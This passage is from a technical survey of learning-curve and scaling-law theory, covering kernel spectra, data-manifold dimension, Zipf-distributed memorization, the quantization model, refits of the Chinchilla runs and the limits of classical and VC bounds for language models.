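With a little noise, the curve starts at the faster rate and slows once the unexplained part falls to about the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For $s=1/2$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the unexplained part reaches that level with 10,000 features, and the learner needs about 50,000 examples before fitting that many features is worthwhile. An exponent measured on clean data may therefore be too optimistic for larger samples. According to *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), Hugo Cui and colleagues worked out this crossover in 2021.

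### Kernel regression and its spectrum

So far, the learner has started with a ranking of features by importance. In kernel regression, that ranking comes from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. This is equivalent to linear regression on a usually infinite list of features, called the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much weight the kernel gives it, and the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum. The method learns features with large eigenvalues first, so the learning curve depends on how much of the target is made up of features with small eigenvalues.

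Spigler and colleagues (2020) tested this on two image collections in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to tell one group of five classes from the other five in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers estimated the eigenfunctions from the similarities between images and measured how quickly the labels' coefficients decayed along the list. If the labels contain no noise, the error after $n$ examples should be roughly the part of the target beyond the first $n$ features.

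| Dataset | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Pixel values per image | Effective dimension of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.4 | 784 | about 15 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 3,072 | about 35 |

Two different kernels gave nearly the same exponents, as did regression and classification, which suggests that the exponents mainly reflect the data. The agreement is good for MNIST but looser than it seems for CIFAR10, because when exponents are small, a slight difference between them greatly changes how much data is needed. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.1 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

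The last column measures how many directions the images vary in, not $k(n)$. In $q$ dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour among $n$ others shrinks as $n^{-1/q}$, and Spigler and colleagues estimated $q$ from this rate. Without noise, the exponent for a function with $r$ derivatives is $2r/q$. An exponent of 0.4 therefore requires three derivatives in 15 dimensions but over 150 in 784 dimensions, which is implausible.

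The kernel can also limit the exponent. For infinitely smooth artificial targets, Spigler and colleagues found that a Laplace kernel, which produces functions with kinks, gives an exponent of $2(1+1/q)$, while a Gaussian kernel gives an exponential curve.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used a similar argument to predict how a neural network's loss falls with its number of parameters $p$ when data are unlimited. They assume that the network maps its inputs onto a curved surface, or manifold, with $q$ dimensions and divides this surface into about $p$ regions. The width of a region is then about $p^{-1/q}$. Networks made of ReLU units, a common and simple type, compute piecewise linear functions. Within a region, a linear piece misses a smooth function by about the square of the region's width. Squaring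 the miss to get the loss gives

$$\text{excess loss}\;\propto\;p^{-4/q}.$$

Log loss has the same exponent because it is also quadratic for small errors. The rule gives a lower limit on the exponent, since a function with special structure may be easier to approximate.

The rule worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured $q$ separately, from distances between the networks' internal activations, and it was close to 4 divided by the exponent. As predicted, raising the miss to the power $w$ instead of squaring it changed the exponent to about $2w/q$, and when the teacher was a sum of functions of separate inputs, the exponent depended only on the largest of their dimensions.

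Evidence from real data is mixed. The rule fitted CIFAR10, but the loss on MNIST and two other small image collections did not follow a clear power law. For language models, an exponent of 0.076 in model size implies about 53 dimensions, while the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had at least 90. This is consistent with the lower limit, but the two numbers are far from equal. Measurements above about 20 dimensions are also unreliable and usually too low. Activations from a single passage of text had only about 7 dimensions, so a single dimension estimate may not describe text at all.

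*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to the amount of data. If a very large network fits every training example exactly, the relevant width is the distance to the nearest example, $n^{-1/q}$, and the exponent in $n$ is again $4/q$. This is the noise-free rate $2r/q$ for functions with $r=2$ derivatives. With noisy responses, the classical rate is $4/(4+q)$, so for $q=8$ the exponent falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$. In the paper's tests, networks trained to imitate teacher networks followed the $4/q$ rule, but the relationship was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets.

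### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent does not choose a number of features, but the length of the run sets one, because a direction with input variance $\lambda$ takes about $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps to learn at learning rate $\gamma$. Suppose the variances fall as $i^{-(1+s)}$. After $n$ steps, the run has then learned about

$$k(n)=(\gamma n)^{1/(1+s)}$$

directions. With $s=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this is about 316 after a million steps.

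Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved that this count gives the right exponent for Gaussian inputs. They assume that the true coefficients have the same average size in every direction, so a direction's importance is proportional to its variance. Their model has $p$ parameters and sees the inputs only through $p$ random combinations of the features. Apart from a logarithmic factor in $n$, the excess over the noise variance is of order

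$$p^{-s}+n^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

In simulations with $s=1/2$, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. With $s=1$ they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1 and 0.5.

The noise in the learned coefficients adds an error of order $k(n)/n$, or $p/n$ if the model is too small to hold $k(n)$ features. In the noise term, each direction with $\lambda$ above $1/(\gamma n)$ counts as one feature, and each weaker direction counts as $(\lambda\gamma n)^2$ of one. Lin and colleagues describe this term as strictly smaller than the others, which would explain why it does not appear in measured scaling laws, but by their own formula this holds at a fixed learning rate only when the model is small. When the model is large, the noise is of the same order as the unlearned part, and a fit cannot separate the two because they have the same exponent.

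If importance still falls as $i^{-(1+s)}$ but the variances fall faster, as $i^{-u}$ with $u>1+s$, the run reaches only about $n^{1/u}$ directions and the exponent drops to $s/u$. With $s=1/2$ and $u=3$, it is $1/6$ instead of $1/3$. If the variances fall somewhat more slowly than the importance, a suitably small learning rate restores the exponent $s/(1+s)$. Lin and colleagues also analyse variances that fall only slightly faster than $1/i$. If they are about $1/(i\log^2 i)$, for example, the error falls only as $1/\log n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

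Repeating the data allows more training steps without more examples. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends the analysis to several passes and finds that they can beat a single pass in some regimes where data are scarce. For one solvable family of problems, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that $K$ passes over $n$ examples are about as good as one pass over $Kn$ new ones, until $K$ reaches a power of $\log n$. More passes after that don't improve the rate, so repetition changes the rate only by logarithmic factors and leaves the exponent of $n$ the same.

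All of this assumes a power-law spectrum. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) cites studies going back to 1987 that found such spectra in natural data, including images and text. These studies support the assumption about the inputs, but the task also affects how importance falls across directions.

### Memorizing rare items

Hutter analyses a learner that does not generalize at all. Each example is an item, such as a word, with a fixed correct label. The learner stores every item it meets and makes an error only on items it has not met before. If item $i$ has probability $\theta_i$, the next example is item $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, and the previous $n$ examples all missed that item with probability $(1-\theta_i)^n$. The expected error is therefore the total probability of the unseen items:

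$$E_n=\sum_i\theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n .$$

Let the probabilities follow a Zipf distribution, $\theta_i=c\,i^{-(1+a)}$ with $a>0$. Items much more common than $1/n$ have almost certainly appeared, and most items much rarer than that have not. The boundary is where $\theta_i=1/n$, which gives

$$k(n)=(cn)^{1/(1+a)} .$$

The items beyond it have a total probability of about $(c/a)\,k(n)^{-a}$, so the error falls as $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. For the constant, approximate $(1-\theta_i)^n$ by $e^{-n\theta_i}$, replace the sum by an integral over $i$ and substitute $u=n\theta_i$. The result is

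$$E_n\approx\frac{k(n)}{(1+a)\,n}\int_0^\infty u^{-1/(1+a)}e^{-u}\,du .$$

The integral is a constant, equal to $\sqrt\pi$ for $a=1$. With $a=1$ and 10,000 examples, $k(n)$ is 78 and the error is about $0.89\times78/10{,}000$, or 0.69%.

If there are only $m$ items and all are equally likely, the same sum gives

$$E_n=\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^n\approx e^{-n/m}.$$

| Examples | 1,000 equally likely items | Zipf, $a=1$ | Zipf, $a=0.1$ |
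|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.69% | 48% |
| 100,000 | below $10^{-40}$ | 0.22% | 39% |

Each item's contribution to the error falls exponentially in every column. If the items are equally likely, they all become familiar at about the same time, and then nothing remains to learn. Under a Zipf distribution, the contributions of rarer items fall more slowly, so progressively rarer items account for most of the remaining error as the sample grows, and the sum of all the contributions follows a power law.

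This produces a small exponent only if the frequencies fall slowly with rank. Hutter shows that if they fall exponentially, the error is of order $1/n$.

In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so $a$ is close to zero and the formula predicts an exponent close to zero. Hutter calculated the learning curve from the word frequencies in a 20,469-word passage of a book and fitted an exponent of about 0.25 over the first 1,000 examples. The fitted exponent is higher because the passage contains a finite number of different words. The frequencies add up to one only because the list of words ends, and the curve eventually becomes exponential. The exponent measured over this range therefore depends on where the list ends as well as on Zipf's law.

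### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same argument to skills instead of words. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a way of continuing a numbered list. It also assumes that the network either has a piece or lacks it, and that piece $i$ is useful on a share of examples proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. If learning a piece takes $\tau$ relevant examples, then $n$ examples are enough to learn about $(cn/\tau)^{1/(1+a)}$ pieces, and the exponent of the error curve is again $a/(1+a)$. A larger $\tau$ raises the error but doesn't change the exponent.

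The model also predicts how the loss depends on network size. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to $p$, and the loss falls as $p^{-a}$. The size exponent is then $a$, and the data exponent should be $a/(1+a)$. The two exponents in Lin and colleagues' regression are related in the same way. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with published measurements and found the data too messy to tell whether it holds. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a size exponent of 0.34, which would imply a data exponent of 0.25, while their fitted value was 0.28.

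Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each task was to say whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and the task frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with $a=0.4$. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. But the exponents did not match the theory well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, and the measured value was 0.45. Rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as the 0.81 power of one over frequency. Using that power in the formula raises the prediction only to 0.35. The number of tasks learned from $n$ examples grew about as predicted once Michaud and colleagues included tasks that the network learned after the point where they would have stopped training.

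*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. Both models predict a size exponent of zero when frequencies are proportional to one over rank, which disagrees with measurements.

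Evidence for quanta in real language models is weaker. The size exponent across six Pythia models was 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank to the power 1.083. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's parameters. The group sizes fell with rank to the power of about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. On the artificial problem, where the true power was 1.4, the same method gave 1.1. They also found that the loss on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes, so most predictions would have to depend on many quanta at once.

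### Zipf-distributed tokens and model width

Enoch and Dohmatob study a simpler predictor with an explicit number of tokens, a bigram model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. An unrestricted bigram model has a separate row of probabilities for every token, while theirs must compress these rows into a representation of width $w$. If token frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+a)}$, with $a>0$, the compression error falls as $w^{-a}$.

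Their measured frequencies fall more slowly than this requires, with powers of 0.935 in WikiText-2 and 0.944 in OpenWebText, two collections of English text. On an endless list, such frequencies would have an infinite sum, so the size of the vocabulary, $v$, has to enter the formula. When the power is exactly 1 and $w$ is much smaller than $v$, the compression error is proportional to

$$\frac{\log(v/w)}{\log v}.$$

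With 50,000 tokens, widening the representation from 500 to 5,000 cuts this ratio from 0.43 to 0.21. When the power is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, widening the representation hardly helps until $w$ is a sizeable fraction of $v$. The formulas closely matched experiments on both collections.

These results concern model width and are not learning curves. They compare with the best unrestricted bigram model on the same training data, and sample size enters only through a correction of order $v/n$. Enoch and Dohmatob cite earlier work for the other resources. For $a>0$, Hutter obtained the exponent $a/(1+a)$ for the number of examples, as did Vivien Cabannes and colleagues in 2024. In 2025, Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach found the same exponent for the number of gradient descent steps.

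| Problem | Exponent in data | Exponent in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features with noise (Lin and colleagues) | $s/(1+s)$ | $s$ |
| Weak features without noise (Bahri and colleagues) | $s$ | $s$ |
| Smooth function on a $q$-dimensional surface, without noise | $4/q$ | $4/q$ |
| Memorized items (Hutter) | $a/(1+a)$ | not modelled |
| Quanta (Michaud and colleagues) | $a/(1+a)$ | $a$ |
| Compressed bigram model (Enoch and Dohmatob) | not modelled | $a$, in width |

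### The number of things learned, divided by $n$

Weak features and rare items lead to the same exponent because in both cases the error is of order $k(n)/n$. For memorized items, this follows from counting. Let $K(n)$ be the expected number of different items among $n$ examples. The next example raises this number by one exactly when it is new, which is also when the learner makes an error, so

$$E_n=K(n+1)-K(n).$$

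If $K(n)$ grows as $n^{1/(1+a)}$, this difference is about $K(n)/\big((1+a)n\big)$. The average error over the first $n$ predictions is exactly $K(n)/n$, because each first appearance counts as one error.

With a fixed number $m$ of items, the current error falls exponentially, but the average error over the run is about $m/n$. With noisy labels, the current error also falls as $1/n$. Item $i$ has appeared about $n\theta_i$ times, so an average of its labels has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/(n\theta_i)$. The item comes up with probability $\theta_i$, so it adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error, whatever its frequency. Each learned item therefore adds as much error as a fitted coefficient does in a regression, and the $K(n)$ learned items together add about $\sigma^2K(n)/n$. Hutter proved a version of this for squared loss with noisy yes-or-no labels.

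The error therefore falls as $1/n$ when $k$ is fixed, and more slowly when $k$ grows as a power of $n$. Bahri and colleagues saw both kinds of curve in neural networks. When the network's size was fixed and there was much more data than parameters, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank as $1/n$, regardless of architecture and dataset. Networks large enough to fit all their training data had smaller exponents that depended on the dataset. Merging image classes into broader ones left those exponents unchanged, but changing the images or adding noise to them affected the exponents strongly.

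The relation has exceptions. In noise-free regression, $k(n)$ is proportional to $n$, yet the error still falls. In one-pass training, the error can be much larger than $k(n)/n$ if important features lie in directions where the inputs barely vary. The relation also does not show what the $k(n)$ things are. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* argues that rare items and weak features cannot be distinguished by the shape of a curve. It also notes that the formula $a/(1+a)$ had already appeared in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work.

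When regression uses the best $k$, a small change in $k$ barely affects the error, so a slightly larger sample helps only by reducing the noise in the coefficients already fitted. The exponent at any point on the curve therefore equals the share of the excess error that comes from this noise. This share is one third for $s=1/2$ and four fifths for $s=4$. When there are no features left to add, all of the excess error comes from this noise, so the exponent is one.

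Suppose the list of features with $s=1/2$ ends at number 10,000, and the noise variance is 1. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the curve's average exponent is 0.36, close to the $1/3$ for an infinite list. Between 100,000 and a million examples, the average is 0.54. At two million examples, $k(n)$ reaches 10,000, and the exponent is one from then on.

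## Measured learning curves of neural networks and language models

The learning curves of neural networks trained on real data rarely have an exponent of one. Most measured exponents lie between 0.07 and 0.6, and they depend heavily on whether the fit includes an error floor and whether the model grows with the data.

### Four domains in 2017

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper from Baidu, measured learning curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, the researchers shuffled a large training set and took subsets of it, each about twice as large as the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. At each size they searched for the model that did best on one fixed validation set, so larger samples usually went with larger models.

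The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so even on the steepest curve, halving the error took about 7 times as much data. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the curves without changing their slopes.

The exponent in the translation experiment depended heavily on the design. The training set had 4.5 million German–English sequences, with about 130 million tokens in each language, and the error was the share of tokens the model got wrong. The researchers first tried to match the conditions of classical theory, which they read as predicting an exponent of 0.5. They fixed the model's size and fitted a power law plus a constant. The exponent was 0.36 for a model with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. When they instead used the best model at each sample size, the exponent dropped to 0.128.

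Part of that drop may come from irreducible error. The general formula in the 2017 study is a pure power law with no floor term, so any irreducible error flattens the curve. But the fixed-size fits did include a floor, and their exponents were still below 0.5. The researchers noted that they could not control the data distribution or guarantee that the network could represent the correct rule.

### Two early laws for language models

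In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes on subsets of a text collection. According to Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, their single-variable fits gave exponents of about 0.095 in data and 0.076 in model size. Their joint formula was

$$L(N,D)=\left[\Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D},$$

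where $N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. The loss goes to zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so the formula has no irreducible error.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues added the missing floor, a constant loss that more data and parameters cannot remove. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, using 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Their fit gave exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size.

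Hoffmann and colleagues also analysed their runs in two other ways, one of which has become more popular than the full fit. This method compares models trained with the same amount of compute and finds the best size for each budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users. The method cannot measure a learning curve because the best model size grows as compute to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. The best size would grow as the square root of compute whether both exponents were 0.1 or both were 1.

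### Refits of the Chinchilla runs

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the individual results from a figure in the Chinchilla paper in 2024. They found that the published parameters disagreed with the paper's other two analyses. Barkeshli and colleagues used the recovered data, which cover 245 runs, dropped the five with the highest loss and refitted the formula:

$$L(N,D)=1.8172+\frac{477.82}{N^{0.3473}}+\frac{2143.62}{D^{0.3672}} .$$

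At this data exponent, halving the excess error takes 6.6 times as much data instead of about 12 times.

The refit also raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. This increase of 0.13 nats is larger than the whole refitted data term for Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), which is 0.074 nats. The original coefficient of 410.7 and exponent of 0.28 give a data term of about 0.16 nats. Both data terms are extrapolations, because none of the fitted runs was nearly as large as Chinchilla.

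The refitted curve shows how a fit without a floor could produce an exponent as low as 0.095. If the model is so large that its own term is negligible, the loss above the floor is 37% of the total loss at one billion tokens and 20% at ten billion. Multiplying the curve's exponent, 0.3672, by these shares gives apparent exponents of 0.14 and 0.07. The 2020 runs used different text, so this calculation illustrates the effect rather than reanalyzing those runs, but the missing floor is large enough to account for most of the gap between 0.095 and 0.37.

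Even 0.37 is an average over quite different curves. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, with its own floor and exponent, most exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6. The mean was 0.41 after they removed two extreme outliers. The separate fits had about a sixth of the single formula's mean squared error, though some improvement was inevitable because they have many more adjustable numbers. The exponents also changed with the range of data used in the fit.

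Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on web text in a single pass, tuning the learning rate. Two-layer models with a 100-token context had exponents of 0.48 to 0.55. With a 50-token context, a smaller batch and a different rule for scaling the weights and learning rates, the exponents averaged 0.41 for two-layer models and 0.36 for four-layer models.

| Measurement | Model size as data grow | Floor in the fit | Data exponent |
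|---|---|---|---|
| Four domains, 2017 | best at each sample size | no | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| Translation, 2017 | fixed | yes | 0.30 and 0.36 |
| OpenAI transformers, 2020 | large enough not to limit the loss | no | about 0.095 |
| Chinchilla runs, original fit, 2022 | one formula for all sizes | yes | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla runs, refit | one formula for all sizes | yes | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla runs, refit by size | fixed | yes | mostly 0.3 to 0.6 |
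| Two-layer transformers, context of 100 | fixed | yes | 0.48 to 0.55 |

They also trained transformers on artificial sequences for which a classical method has a known rate. Each sequence was a random walk on a network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links. Predicting the next point requires only a table of transition probabilities, and a learner that estimates this table by counting transitions has an excess log loss that falls as $1/D$. The transformers had an average exponent of 0.75 on this task and 0.55 on sequences from a bigram model of English, where counting also achieves $1/D$. So a transformer trained in one pass can learn more slowly than the classical rate even where counting is enough to achieve it, although the random-walk results depended on careful tuning.

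### Model size and data interact

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that the same increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. Under the refit, going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.044 nats whether the model has 100 million or 70 billion parameters.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested whether the loss $L$ is a sum of separate terms for model size $N$ and data $D$, using two large sets of training runs. One has 404 runs with 25 model sizes, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and 1 to 512 billion tokens. The other has 134 runs over a similar range. They estimated the mixed derivative $\partial^2L/\partial N\,\partial D$, which measures how the benefit of extra data changes with model size and is zero if the terms are separate. The estimates were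 nonzero across the whole range and mostly negative, which means larger models gain more from additional data.

Their remedy is one extra exponent, $k$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

With $k=1$ this is the Chinchilla formula, and the mixed derivative is negative only if $k$ is below one. For an extremely large model, the first term inside the brackets vanishes and the excess falls as $D^{-k\beta}$. For a small model with plentiful data, the first term dominates, and expanding around it shows that the excess above that model's own floor falls as $D^{-\beta}$, which is steeper when $k<1$. The data exponent therefore depends on model size, even when all the runs follow the same formula.

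The added exponent reduced prediction errors by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 in most tests. The most demanding test used runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit. In that test, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% of the loss on the smaller set of runs, but barely changed on the larger set, from 2.5% to 2.3%. At a loss of 2 nats, an error of 2.3% is about 0.05 nats, or two thirds of Chinchilla's refitted data term. A formula can therefore predict total loss well and still poorly estimate the part that more data would remove.

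### Different parameters, nearly equal fits

Many developers train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. Kricheli and colleagues show why such runs cannot separate the effect of data from that of model size. If $D=rN$ and the two exponents are equal, the excess becomes

$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{(rN)^\alpha}=\frac{A+Br^{-\alpha}}{N^\alpha}.$$

The runs determine only the sum in the numerator, so attributing nearly all of the excess to small models fits them as well as attributing nearly all of it to limited data. Real exponents differ slightly, which in principle makes it possible to separate the two contributions, but the estimates remain extremely sensitive to noise.

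Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters to test this. In 97% of comparisons, designs that varied data and model size independently of each other predicted held-out losses better than fixed-ratio designs. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their criterion for reliably separating the data and model-size terms, but the Chinchilla runs met it comfortably.

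A good design does not remove the problem entirely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including those recovered from the Chinchilla paper. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well and extended each curve to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Under the most pessimistic fit, reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic one, depending on the set of runs.

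Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, because the standard procedure's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the best possible. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum that differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Since the curves agree where there are data, these results cast more doubt on forecasts than on the finding that exponents are well below one.

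### The classical prediction for Chinchilla

For a model with $p$ parameters, the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood predicts an excess log loss of $p/(2n)$. For Chinchilla this is

$$\frac{70\times10^9}{2\times1.4\times10^{12}}=0.025\ \text{nats},$$

about a third of the refitted data term. The two numbers are close enough that one might suspect the classical law of being roughly right. The way they change with data rules this out.

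| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | $p/(2n)$, 70 billion parameters | Refitted data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 14 trillion | 200 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |
| 140 trillion | 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.014 |

The curves cross at about 250 billion tokens. The fitted excess is below the classical prediction with less data and above it with more. To match the fitted term, $p$ in the classical formula would have to be about 48 billion at 140 billion tokens and 208 billion at 1.4 trillion, so no fixed number of parameters reproduces the fitted curve.

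Several assumptions behind $p/(2n)$ fail here. The formula requires a sample that is large relative to $p$, and 20 tokens per parameter is barely enough even for the small networks that Müller and colleagues tested. It also requires a single best parameter setting with positive curvature in every direction, while large networks have many nearly flat directions.

Another assumption is that training reaches the minimum of the training loss. Chinchilla was trained on most of its text only once, so part of its data term may come from unfinished optimization, which more tokens would also reduce.

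The model also cannot reproduce the true distribution of text exactly, so $\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})$ replaces $p$ and can be larger or smaller. If the model's probabilities could be exactly right, the gradients at the best parameters would be uncorrelated from one token to the next, and the formula would still hold even though the tokens are dependent. With a wrong model, the gradients from neighbouring tokens in a document can be positively correlated, so a trillion tokens may carry less information than a trillion independent examples.

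Developers also rarely hold $p$ fixed. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, $p/(2n)$ stays constant, but the refitted data term falls as $D^{-0.3672}$.

### A VC bound for the same model

VC theory concerns yes-or-no labels, so consider a narrower task for a network of Chinchilla's size, such as predicting whether the next token is "the". Suppose, generously, that the network's VC dimension $d$ equals its number of parameters. Then $n/d$ is 20. If the labels contained no noise and the network fitted all of them, the guarantee for consistent classifiers would limit its error to

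$$\frac{2d}{n}\log_2\frac{2en}{d}=0.1\times\log_2(108.7)\approx0.68 .$$

A program that always answers "no" would be wrong only a few percent of the time, so a guarantee of 68% is worthless.

Text is not free of noise, and the corresponding guarantee for noisy labels is even weaker. A standard version of the double-sample argument bounds the gap between training error and true error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{8d}{n}\ln\frac{2en}{d}}=\sqrt{0.4\times4.69}\approx1.37 .$$

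Both errors lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would take about 8,600 examples per parameter, or 600 trillion tokens. The actual VC dimension $d$ of a deep network is probably larger than its number of parameters, because known lower bounds for ReLU networks also grow with the number of layers. A larger $d$ would weaken the guarantee further.

Better constants would not help much. Under the same assumption about $d$, the sharp worst-case limit of about $0.17\sqrt{d/n}$ is 3.8 percentage points, so no learner can guarantee a smaller excess error on every data source. The limit also applies to misclassification, whereas the measured curves for language models show log loss, which can be arbitrarily large on a single token. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* likewise describes VC bounds as usually loose or even vacuous for real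 applications.

### Where deep networks do follow one over $n$

Bahri and colleagues found the classical exponent in deep networks by keeping the network fixed and training it on far more examples than it had parameters. Their theory distinguishes four regimes, according to whether data or parameters are scarce and which of the two the experimenter varies.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Relative sizes | How the loss approaches its limit |
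|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Network | much more data than parameters | $1/D$ |
| Width of the network | Data | many more parameters than data | $1/\text{width}$ |
| Data | Very large network | many more parameters than data | $D^{-b}$, with $b$ depending on the data |
| Network | Very large dataset | much more data than parameters | $N^{-b}$, with $b$ depending on the data |

The argument for the $1/D$ regime compares training on a finite sample with training on unlimited data. With unlimited data, a fixed training procedure leads to some final set of weights. With a large but finite sample, each gradient differs slightly from its unlimited-data value, and the final weights shift by a random amount of order $1/\sqrt D$. Averaged over possible training sets, the first-order effects of these shifts on the loss cancel and second-order effects remain, so the average test loss differs from its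 limit by an amount proportional to $1/D$.

Unlike the derivation of $p/(2n)$, this argument does not require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, as long as the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the data. But it gives only the exponent, and the constant may have little relation to $p/2$. Bahri and colleagues did not prove the result for small batches, but they expected it to hold on average if settings such as batch size stay fixed as the dataset grows.

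They believed that their experiments were the first to show the $1/n$ rate in deep networks on realistic data. In a simpler demonstration, they had a linear model learn from the outputs of a random network applied to handwritten digits, and all four regimes appeared. The deep-network experiments show that such networks can learn at the $1/n$ rate, even though the error of large models falls more slowly.

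The 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues already contained this rate. If $N$ is fixed and $D$ is large, expanding the bracket in powers of $D_c/D$ gives a first correction proportional to $1/D$. The formula gives the exponent of 0.095 only when the model is effectively unlimited in size. The additive Chinchilla formula uses the same data exponent for all $N$ and $D$.

Frontier training stays out of the $1/D$ regime largely because reaching it would waste compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If there is so much data that the data term has almost vanished, moving some of the compute to a larger model would usually lower the loss. Compute-optimal training therefore keeps the data and model-size terms similar. Under the refit, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.082 nats from limited model size plus 0.074 from limited data.

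Some developers train small models on far more tokens than this because small models are cheaper to run. But the Chinchilla runs went up to 341 tokens per parameter, and the exponents at fixed model size were still mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. One reason may be that training in a single pass takes longer as the data grow, so the procedure changes along the curve. Bahri and colleagues compare every sample size with one fixed limit, and a network that is still improving with further steps has not reached that limit.

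### The loss histories of OpenAI and Anthropic

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presented OpenAI's record of pretraining log loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and proposed the loss as a measure that developers could share. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) presented a similar record for Anthropic. In both records, the loss falls over time.

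Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organization METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

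These plots have dates rather than sample sizes on the horizontal axis, so they are not learning curves. Between models, OpenAI may have changed the amount and mix of data, the size and design of the network, and the training method.

A power law in $n$ is compatible with both of Cotra and Denain's slopes. If the excess loss is $x=BD^{-\beta}$ and only the amount of data changes, the loss falls each year by approximately

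$$\beta\,x\,g,$$

where $g$ is the yearly increase in $\ln D$. With steady growth in data, $x$ shrinks and the loss falls more and more slowly. The acceleration therefore shows that something other than steady growth in data took place, but it does not show that $\beta$ changed. If $\beta$ and $x$ were about the same before and after February 2026, $g$ would have to be seven times as large. Data that had been doubling every year would have to grow about 140-fold. A larger model or a better training method could produce the same fall with much less data, by reducing the other term in the loss or the constant $B$.

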